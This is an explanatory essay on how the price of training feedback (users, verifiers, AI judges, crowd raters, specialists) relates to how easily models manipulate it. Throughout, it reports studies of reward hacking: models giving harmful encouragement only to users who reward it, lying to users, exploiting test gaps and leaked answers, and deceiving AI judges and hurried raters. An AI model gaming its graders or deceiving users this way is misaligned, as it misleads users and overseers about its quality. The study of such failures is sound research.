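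The team then changed the therapy-style conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background details and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

One remedy, adding safety examples, did little even when they made up 75% of the training data. Another, having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training, helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead began talking users out of their trips.

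All the ratings in these experiments came from simulated users. The results matter only if at least a few real users also reward bad advice, which seems plausible after the GPT-4o update.

A larger follow-up suggests that bigger models aren't reliably safer. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three of these settings, with half the simulated users open to manipulation. Larger models exploited those users less in therapy conversations, but more when users asked a general chatbot for advice or discussed politics. The team traced this difference to factors such as whether the model was playing a therapist and whether it had to work out from a message what the user wanted to hear. The models were older and had at most 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

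*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured satisfaction and misleading language in the same models. After RLHF, more than 80% of replies got a perfect rating, 48% more than before. All four kinds of misleading language the paper tracked also became more common, including unsupported claims and true statements that give a false impression.

Companies that train on real users' reactions have had similar problems. Meta tried models that predict users' ratings but decided against using them directly as a reward, according to *CharacterFlywheel*. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or saying goodnight, but rarely to a useful clarifying question. Meta kept the predictions as an extra score for choosing between replies.

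Cursor reports more success. According to Jackson and colleagues, training on users' reactions raised the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. They argue that people trying to get work done are harder to fool than a simulation. Even so, their model twice learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Both times it exploited the way Cursor turned users' reactions into rewards, rather than any misjudgment by the users.

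A model can tailor manipulation to a user more easily than to a paid rater. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But a user's messages may reveal that person's opinions and weaknesses.

### Automated verifiers

The result of an automated check doesn't depend on how persuasive the model is. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable by a program wherever possible, partly because a model can find gaps in a learned reward model more easily than in a program.

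The closest thing to a direct test comes from mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes the same kind of training with several verifiers, including a set of fixed rules for comparing answers and a small language model trained to check them. At regular points, GPT-4o independently graded answers to 1,000 training questions from the model being trained.

After about 450 rounds, the specially trained verifier's scores had diverged far from GPT-4o's. The model's accuracy then fell, and training eventually collapsed. With the fixed rules, scores stayed close to GPT-4o's. The verifier had done well on a fixed test before training began, so this problem could not have been foreseen from its test result.

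Fixed rules protect against errors only in the parts of an answer they check. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model has to convert six digits into six pairs, but the verifier checks only the last pair. An answer with five wrong pairs and a correct last one earns the same full reward as a perfect answer. Real test suites have similar gaps, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-Bench Pro.

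A model can also get past a verifier if it finds the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that this happened in early test runs that weren't properly sealed off. Across six groups of tests, runs in which agents exploited the leak scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. These figures show how much a leak can inflate a score, but not how often models exploit one.

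A developer who finds a gap like this can close it permanently by adding the missing test, whereas nobody can edit out a rater's liking for confident answers. Until the developer adds the test, the model gets rewarded every time it exploits the gap, and it can learn to do so quickly.

### AI judges

AI judges can grade work that no fixed rule covers, but a model can sway them with its writing style. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists wordiness and sycophancy among the ways a model can do this. The GPT-3.5 judge in Tencent's experiment gave high marks to detailed wrong answers. Judges may also favour writing like their own, as OpenAI suspected of its automated grader for office work.

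A small test can make a judge look more reliable than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a project in which developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with people on 80% of a small set of examples. With the same instructions, it agreed with people on 51.9% of the full set.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model trains against a judge for a long time. A fairly strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9 as the standard of quality. The team trained smaller judges to predict those scores, trained chat models on the smaller judges' scores, and then had gpt-oss-120b grade the chat models' answers.

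With judges that scored answers immediately, most of the chat models eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Giving the judge a rubric didn't prevent it either, although the rubric made the judge agree more closely with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test.

The chat model learned to deceive both the judge that reasoned before scoring and gpt-oss-120b, whose rising scores made the problem seem solved until the researchers read the answers. The same tricks worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the chat model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn it about the tricks didn't help.

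Reasoning made judging more expensive. The judge wrote an average of 982 tokens per answer at high effort, compared with 43 at low effort. At GPT-6.2 Sol's price, 982 tokens would cost about a cent. Chat models trained with the low-effort judge lost more quality, as judged by gpt-oss-120b. The high-effort judge was harder to fool in obvious ways, but the model trained with it was better at fooling other judges.

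*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence for expensive judges. It compares GPT-4o mini with gpt-oss-120b, which costs much more to run. When GPT-4o mini gave the rewards, its scores for medical and science answers rose sharply, but a separate panel of graders saw much less improvement. On HealthBench, the model being trained improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the model was still improving at the end of training, although the panel continued to reject some of the points the judge had awarded.

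This result affects how to interpret the HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported, since they also used GPT-4o mini for their rewards. Some of the gain was probably real, because the model trained with the same judge in the later experiment improved for a while. But Liu and colleagues' chat model learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b, the judge that did well in that experiment. A judge that works in one training run may fail in a longer run or on a different kind of task.

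### Raters in a hurry

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The passage questions had known answers and the programs had thorough tests, so the researchers could check whether people's judgments were correct.

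Thirty-five freelancers hired through Upwork judged the reading answers, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so the readers had to skim.

The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot replies and the other on judgements of similar reading answers. The last two columns of the table cover questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

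| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators were making an effort, because the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and the readers used their full three minutes both times. Their judgements also weren't especially cheap. Readers earned $1.50 per judgement, or $3 if it was correct, which is nine to 18 times the 17 cents that Bansal and colleagues paid.

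The study has a serious problem, though. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found that the model saw only the beginning of each passage during training. That wasn't enough to answer the question in about 86–88% of cases, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage.

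Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions. About a third of the prompts in the programming task had also been cut short.

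The original paper's first author defended the missing passages on the grounds that the human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't seen the whole story either. Some real raters also can't check the facts and have to go by how the answer sounds. So the experiment still shows that a model can learn to persuade people when its reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF will usually have this effect. Carroll also co-wrote the study of simulated users, and he and his co-authors accept that training on users' ratings has caused the problem in practice.

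A hurried rater's preference may not be very firm. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people choose between unfamiliar texts, then secretly swapped their choices. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Most of the 15 AI judges tested detected a swap when their earlier reasoning was still visible, but without it they missed more than half. Explicit social pressure swayed nearly all of them. The researcher did the influencing, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn to influence raters.

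Even a slight preference can become a strong habit in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically that if replies that agree with the user earn more reward on average than other replies, training pushes the model towards agreement. In a simple case with two possible replies, the standard penalty for drifting from the original model gives:

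**trained odds of agreeing = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1 / penalty weight)**

Suppose a user is wrong about something, and 60% of raters prefer the reply that agrees with the user. The odds that a rater prefers that reply are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the model starts out agreeing half the time and the penalty weight is 0.1, its odds of agreeing become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. A model trained to this point would agree 98% of the time, even though 40% of the raters preferred the other reply.

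The same process may help explain what Lambert calls "chattiness", the long replies full of bullet points and emojis that models tend to produce after RLHF. Shapira and colleagues propose deducting just enough reward from replies that agree with the user to stop training from making agreement more common. The developer has to recognise the bias before applying such a deduction, and the next bias might be harder to spot.

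### Specialists

A physician knows which drug doses are dangerous and usually spends much longer on an answer than a crowd rater would. Both the knowledge and the extra time should make a physician less likely to give a confident mistake a high grade. But there doesn't seem to be a published study that trains a model on specialists' grades and checks whether the grades rise faster than the quality of the model's answers.

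The indirect evidence is mixed. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update when ordinary users didn't, though they never identified sycophancy as the problem. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code and write their own tests, but still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. They were students working to a time limit, and the study didn't compare them with more or less skilled evaluators.

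*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on testing mental health chatbots, cites a review that found most major RLHF papers don't report how often their raters agreed with each other, so readers can't tell how consistent the raters were. Even specialists who agree with each other might share a weakness for polished writing.

The high price of specialists partly protects their feedback from a model's influence. In Liu and colleagues' chat model, the most effective tricks emerged after 700 to 1,000 training steps. If each step used 1,024 scores, 700 steps would need about 717,000 scores and cost $45 million at $63 each. Developers are unlikely to buy that many, so a model gets few chances to learn which tricks work on specialists.

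In practice, though, a developer uses specialists' labels to train a reward model, or has an AI judge apply their rubric. The reward model or judge then scores the model being trained, which can score well without fooling a specialist. Liu and colleagues' experiment had a similar setup, with gpt-oss-120b in the specialist's place. The smaller judges trained on its scores agreed with it closely on a fixed test, but most of the chat models still learned to get high scores from them with worse answers.

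### Price against influence

Some evidence suggests that cheaper AI judges are easier to influence. The pattern doesn't hold across all the sources, because a good verifier costs less to run than most AI judges and is harder to sway. How easily a grader is influenced seems to depend more on whether it can check the work directly or has to rely on an impression of it than on its cost.

Low prices do give a model far more opportunities to find a judge's weaknesses, because a developer can buy more judgements. The $63 that buys one specialist judgement would buy roughly 300,000 short judgements from GPT-6 Luna, at about 0.02 cents each.

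No published experiment seems to have compared users, raters, specialists, AI judges and verifiers under equal training pressure. The closest experiments compare different AI judges with each other, or AI verifiers with fixed rules. The ratings in the table are therefore only rough judgements that combine results from different models, tasks and lengths of training.

| Source | Cost per judgement | Openness to influence | Evidence |
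|---|---|---|---|
| Product users | Almost nothing | High | The GPT-4o update, simulated users and two companies' experience |
| Automated verifier | About 0.2 cents to run a ten-minute test suite, often 6 cents to $6.25 including the task | Low where the checks are complete, high where they have gaps | One direct comparison in mathematics, plus leaks and faulty tests |
| AI judge, short answer | 0.02–1.8 cents | High in long training runs | Several training experiments |
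| AI judge with reasoning | 0.2–17.8 cents | Lower at first, but still high in one long run | One main experiment |
| Crowd raters | 17 cents | Probably moderate, higher when they can't check the facts | Known biases and a mathematical argument |
| Skilled raters with 3–10 minutes | $1–9 in pay | Probably high when they can't check the facts | One disputed study |
| Specialists | About $63 | Probably lower, but unmeasured | No direct test |

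## Do costs push developers toward sources open to influence?

Specialists are expensive, so developers have a strong reason not to pay them to read much of what a model writes. Large developers have much less financial reason to pick an easily fooled AI judge over a better one, because both usually cost little compared with the computing in a training run. Where an automated verifier can do the work, the cheap option is often also harder to influence.

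The worry is about a particular kind of purchase. A developer sets a target for measured quality, such as a score on a test, and buys the cheapest mix of feedback that reaches it. The score has two parts:

**measured quality = real quality + credit for faults the test misses**

Suppose a developer is aiming for a test score of 80% and can train its model against either of two AI judges. In the earlier comparison, judging 640,000 answers once cost $57,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which reasoned first, and $1,450 with Sol, which gave short explanations. The other figures here are invented. The model trained with Astra answers 80% of the test questions well. The model trained with Sol answers 74% well and gives wrong answers to another 7%, but words them so confidently that Sol accepts them.

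The second model scores 74% if specialists grade the test, and the developer pays for Astra. If Sol grades it, the score rises to 81% and the developer saves $55,550. The higher score includes credit for wrong answers, so the developer accepts a model that fools its grader without having decided to do so.

For costs to push developers toward sources that are open to influence, developers have to choose on price once a model meets its target, and the cheaper source has to be easier to influence. The test of whether the model meets its target also has to share that source's weakness, and no independent check can have exposed it. Cheaper AI judges do seem easier to influence, but answer keys and proof checkers don't.

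### Do developers buy on price?

Cost has pushed some developers toward sources open to influence. It led Bansal and colleagues to use AI labels, and Lee and colleagues to use their smallest judge. But Meta decided against using predicted thumbs-up ratings directly as a reward, even though they were almost the cheapest source.

The largest companies could afford far more human feedback than they seem to buy. OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. TIME estimates that human data costs each developer $1 billion a year, which would be about 3% of OpenAI's 2026 figure. *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs*, a recruiter's guide, cites TIME's estimate secondhand from micro1, which sells such data.

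OpenAI's own forecast is lower. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* puts the cost of acquiring training data at $500 million a year, dropping to $200 million. It's unclear how old the documents are. The figures may also include licensed text such as books and news, so the drop doesn't show that OpenAI will buy fewer labels.

With budgets this large, a developer may care more about whether feedback raises a score than about what it costs. In Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a writer who trains language models for a living says AI companies will pay more than 100 times a contractor's $50 an hour to gain a few percentage points on reasoning benchmarks. The claim shows how badly these companies want higher scores. It can't be an hourly price, since Mercor's customers pay about one and a half times what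 its contractors earn.

The problem remains even if developers hardly care about price. A developer who will pay anything for a higher score will also pay for credit the model hasn't earned, as long as it counts toward the score.

Some tests do have the same weakness as the feedback, as with Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench scores and OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update. The argument applies mainly to open-ended work that is both rewarded and tested by AI judges, and much less to work that developers check against fixed answers or have specialists assess.

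Even there, testing needs far fewer judgements than training. A thousand specialist judgements would cost $63,000 and measure a model's success rate to within about three percentage points. An AI judge could reduce the number of specialist judgements needed, but Dorner and colleagues proved that it can't reduce it by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model.

### What an independent check costs

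Suppose a developer buys a million AI labels at one cent each, for $10,000, and then pays specialists $50 each to recheck 2% of them. The 20,000 rechecks cost $1,000,000, or 99% of the total. Rechecking only 0.1% costs $50,000, still five times as much as the labels.

The smaller audit can miss a rare fault completely. If the developer picks the labels at random:

**chance of missing every faulty label = (1 − share rechecked)^(number of faulty labels)**

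| Faulty labels in a million | Chance that a 0.1% audit misses them all | Chance that a 2% audit misses them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 3,000 | 5% | practically zero |
| 1,000 | 37% | practically zero |
| 100 | 90% | 13% |
| 10 | 99% | 82% |

One bad label is rarely enough to show a pattern, though. A specialist who finds that the judge has approved one invented court case may put it down to chance. If it takes five similar cases for anyone to notice the pattern, the small audit has a 95% chance of finding that many only if about 9,200 or more of the million labels have the fault. The large audit has the same chance if about 460 do.

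How much this matters depends on the fault. In a study by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 with such users, and a specialist could see that the advice was bad without knowing how the reward worked. A wrong dose for one uncommon drug, given in one answer out of 10,000, would probably not appear in a sample of that size.

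The 99% figure also makes auditing look less affordable than it is. The chance that a random audit finds a fault depends mainly on how many labels specialists read. A developer with ten million labels could recheck 1,000 of them for the same $50,000 and have the same chance of catching a fault that affects 0.3% of labels. The $1,000,000 audit would cost OpenAI about 0.003% of its planned training budget for 2026, but even the $50,000 audit might cost a university group more than the rest of its project.

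A single audit may come too early. The most effective tricks in Liu and colleagues' experiment emerged after 700 to 1,000 training steps, so specialists who read the answers at step 100 would have missed them. Ten small audits spread over a run would cost $500,000, and developers would have to either pause training for each one or continue without its results.

### Cheap tasks and expensive computing

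The computing that a model uses to attempt a task can cost more than the task itself, and this gives developers a reason to avoid cheap tasks. Erdil and colleagues, whose company Mechanize sells training tasks, made the calculation in August 2025:

**500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per run**

Using the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400. The $15 was the price of output from Grok 4, xAI's model at the time. They used this price because a developer could sell the same computing to customers instead. The 500,000 tokens was a forecast. In their experience, attempts at the hardest training tasks already averaged about 100,000 tokens, and Epoch AI had observed lengths growing fivefold a year.

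Erdil and colleagues argue that if a developer is going to spend $2,400 on computing, it makes little sense to save money by using a $100 task that teaches the model less. They predicted that within about a year, leading developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task.

One commenter in an online discussion agreed with the direction but thought this overstated average spending by a factor of ten or more, because many tasks are shorter and a company's own computing may cost a third of the list price. They also doubted that developers could expand spending on tasks as fast as they buy computing, and expected this spending to stay at around a tenth of the computing bill.

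The prices in Barber and Denain's survey, mostly $200 to $2,000 per task, fall between these two views. A tenth of "a few thousand dollars" is near the bottom of that range, and Mechanize's prediction is at or above the top. But the survey came out in early 2026, before the year in Mechanize's prediction had ended.

The result also changes with token prices. At GPT-6.2 Sol's $10 per million tokens written, the same attempts would cost $320 per run and $1,600 over five runs. At Astra's $40, they would cost $1,280 and $6,400.

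The basic argument is reasonable, even though a seller is making it, because broken tasks waste money on computing. If 30% of tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro, a developer that spends $2,400 on computing for each task wastes an average of $720 per task. It could pay $720 more for a task that was sure to work and still break even.

The same reasoning applies to AI judges. Grading all 320 attempts using Astra with reasoning, at 8.9 cents each, costs about $29. GPT-6 Luna with short explanations would grade them for about 4 cents in total, but that would save only about 1% of what the computing costs. Specialists at $63 per attempt would cost about $20,000, more than eight times the computing. The developer therefore has a strong financial reason to avoid specialists but hardly any to choose the weaker AI judge.

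This assumes the judge reads only a short final result. If Astra had to read all 500,000 tokens of every attempt at $8 per million, the reading alone would cost $1,280, and the developer would have a real incentive to use something cheaper.

Mechanize's argument also applies only to waste that the developer can see. If a task teaches the model nothing, the developer sees that it spent money without improving the model. But if a loose test rewards unfinished work and the developer's benchmark has the same gap, scores rise and the cheap task seems like good value for money.

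### Reasons to keep paying people

Developers keep buying more specialist work, which is the best evidence that they don't simply choose the cheapest source. If they cared only about price, AI labels that cost a fraction of a cent should have shrunk this market. Foody says Mercor had $250 million in gross sales in its latest month and more than 100 customers, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. He was announcing a new investment at the time, but the leaked documents also showed rapid growth.

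Human data can also give a company an advantage over its rivals, who can all rent the same AI judges. In June 2025, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) describes concerns that Meta would see its rivals' development work, and says that Google reportedly planned to leave Scale too. The problems a developer sends to specialists can reveal what its models still get wrong. Concern about exposing that information suggests that human feedback is more than an expensive substitute for AI labels.

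The risk of a public failure gives developers another reason to pay for checking. If withdrawing a model would cost $100 million in lost business and staff time, a $1 million audit that lowers the chance of withdrawal from 3% to 1% saves $2 million on average, twice its price. These figures are invented, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily lose more than $100 million.

These pressures are only a partial answer to the argument, because most of them depend on what the developer or its customers can measure. Specialist data that raises a benchmark score is worth buying even if the benchmark is flawed. Developers also have more reason to fear failures that people will notice. OpenAI restored the old model within days because of GPT-4o's flattery, but slightly overconfident legal advice might go unnoticed for years.

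### Human labels that come from chatbots

A developer can also pay for human feedback and get AI feedback instead. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each in June 2023 to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words. They trained a detector on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts and on human summaries written before ChatGPT existed, and logged the workers' keystrokes.

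The detector classified 15 to 21 of the 46 summaries (33–46%) as written by a language model, depending on the confidence threshold. The sample was small, and the team deliberately chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. GPT-6.2 Sol could write one of these summaries for about a quarter of a cent.

Two years later, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found a much higher rate of AI use on the same site, Mechanical Turk. They ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, and flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 83.7% of participants on Mechanical Turk but only 8% on Prolific. When they asked a separate group of Prolific users to avoid AI, they found no sign of it.

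Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.

Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used a chatbot, but some of the answers were suspicious. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, six of the flagged participants chose Alan Turing, while the others mostly chose family, friends or performers.

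Studies of other survey sites disagree partly because they count different things. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study, funded by Prolific, that found likely non-human text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, compared with about 16% on Mechanical Turk. The study tested for bots that complete whole surveys, and Prolific hasn't made its detector available for outsiders to check. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey in which nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users admitted using AI for some answers, though fewer than 10% said they did so very often.

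Some researchers use crowd workers' answers even when they suspect the answers came from AI. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed came from AI. Twenty-five of the 44 excluded such answers, and six included them without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

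Mechanical Turk has since closed, but higher-priced work has had the same problem. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by Inc., about a Scale AI programme in which supposed experts trained Google's systems in 2023 and 2024. Contributors submitted large amounts of spam, including reasoning written by GPT, and many still got paid. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports a black market in accounts on AI training platforms, so a buyer may not know who is doing the work.

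All of this evidence concerns written answers, but a label is often just a click. A rater can ask a chatbot which of two replies is better without pasting anything into the form, and there seems to be no good measurement of how often this happens. The participants Xu and Malkin flagged did worse than the rest on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67.4% correct against 90.9%), although current chatbots could answer it. Some of them may have used AI for the writing and clicked carelessly on everything else. Careless clicks would mostly add noise to labels, while using a chatbot to choose would add the chatbot's biases.

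When raters rely on the same chatbot, their labels can look better than they are. Suppose a developer gives each pair of replies to four raters, and a third of all raters let the chatbot choose. About 41% of pairs will then have at least two of these raters, who will tend to agree with each other, and the developer may take the higher agreement as a sign of quality. If only 8% of raters let the chatbot choose, the share of pairs with at least two of them falls to about 3%.

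### What Mercor spends on AI

Mercor's spending on AI might look like another case of hidden substitution. In June 2026, Foody told the 20VC podcast that the company was spending more on tokens for its "internal agents" than on "employee head count", according to *Mercor CEO Says It Now Spends More on AI Tokens* (2026). By November, Mercor was spending three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employee salaries, according to Foody's statement on the company's blog, reported in PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

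"Employee salaries" almost certainly leaves out the specialists who do the work for customers, because they are contractors. Foody puts Mercor's gross revenue at $3 billion a year. If two thirds of that goes to contractors, they receive about $2 billion, and three times as much would be $6 billion, twice what customers pay.

Mercor had about 300 employees in October 2025. Assuming it now has 600 who earn an average of $200,000, their salaries would total $120 million and the inference bill would be $360 million, which is less than a fifth of what contractors receive.

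Foody said the agents do recruiting, project management, accounting, fraud detection and candidate evaluation, and that Mercor has conducted more than five million AI-assisted interviews. He didn't mention labelling, so the spending isn't evidence that Mercor sells AI labels as human ones. But AI helps decide who gives human feedback, and applicants have a reason to learn what it selects for.

### From marking answers to writing criteria

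Developers seem to be moving people to different work more than replacing them. TBPN Digest's *Mercor hits $500M ARR run rate in 17 months* (2025) summarises an interview in which Foody described experts writing rubrics for work that is hard to score automatically, such as financial analysis. Mercor (2025) gives the commercial reason in a company post, predicting that people will teach agents a task once "so the agent can do it a million times".

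These are a vendor's accounts of its own business, but Katya's rubric-writing project is consistent with them. People also still check answers directly. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a newspaper report on the thousands of people who check and correct the answers of Google's AI in fields from medicine to astrophysics.

When specialists write rubrics instead of judging answers, they read a much smaller share of the model's work. For $1 million, a developer can have specialists judge about 15,900 answers at $63 each or write about 3,700 rubrics at $270 each. If the model attempts each task 320 times, an AI judge can use those rubrics to grade about 1.2 million answers. If specialists look at two of the model's answers while writing each rubric, they see about 7,400 answers, or 0.6% of those graded.

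Reward models trained on human labels also score huge numbers of answers that nobody reads. Human labels and rubrics differ more in when people see the model's work. Raters who get a new batch every week can notice a habit the model has just picked up, while a specialist who writes a rubric before training has to anticipate it. If the criteria don't cover a trick, the judge may not penalise it. Liu and colleagues discovered their chat model's tricks only by reading its answers.

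Having specialists read some answers late in training would add little to the cost. Reading 300 answers at $63 each would cost $18,900, less than 2% of the $1 million spent on rubrics. If an unwanted behavior appears in 1% of the model's answers, a sample of this size has a 95% chance of including at least one example.
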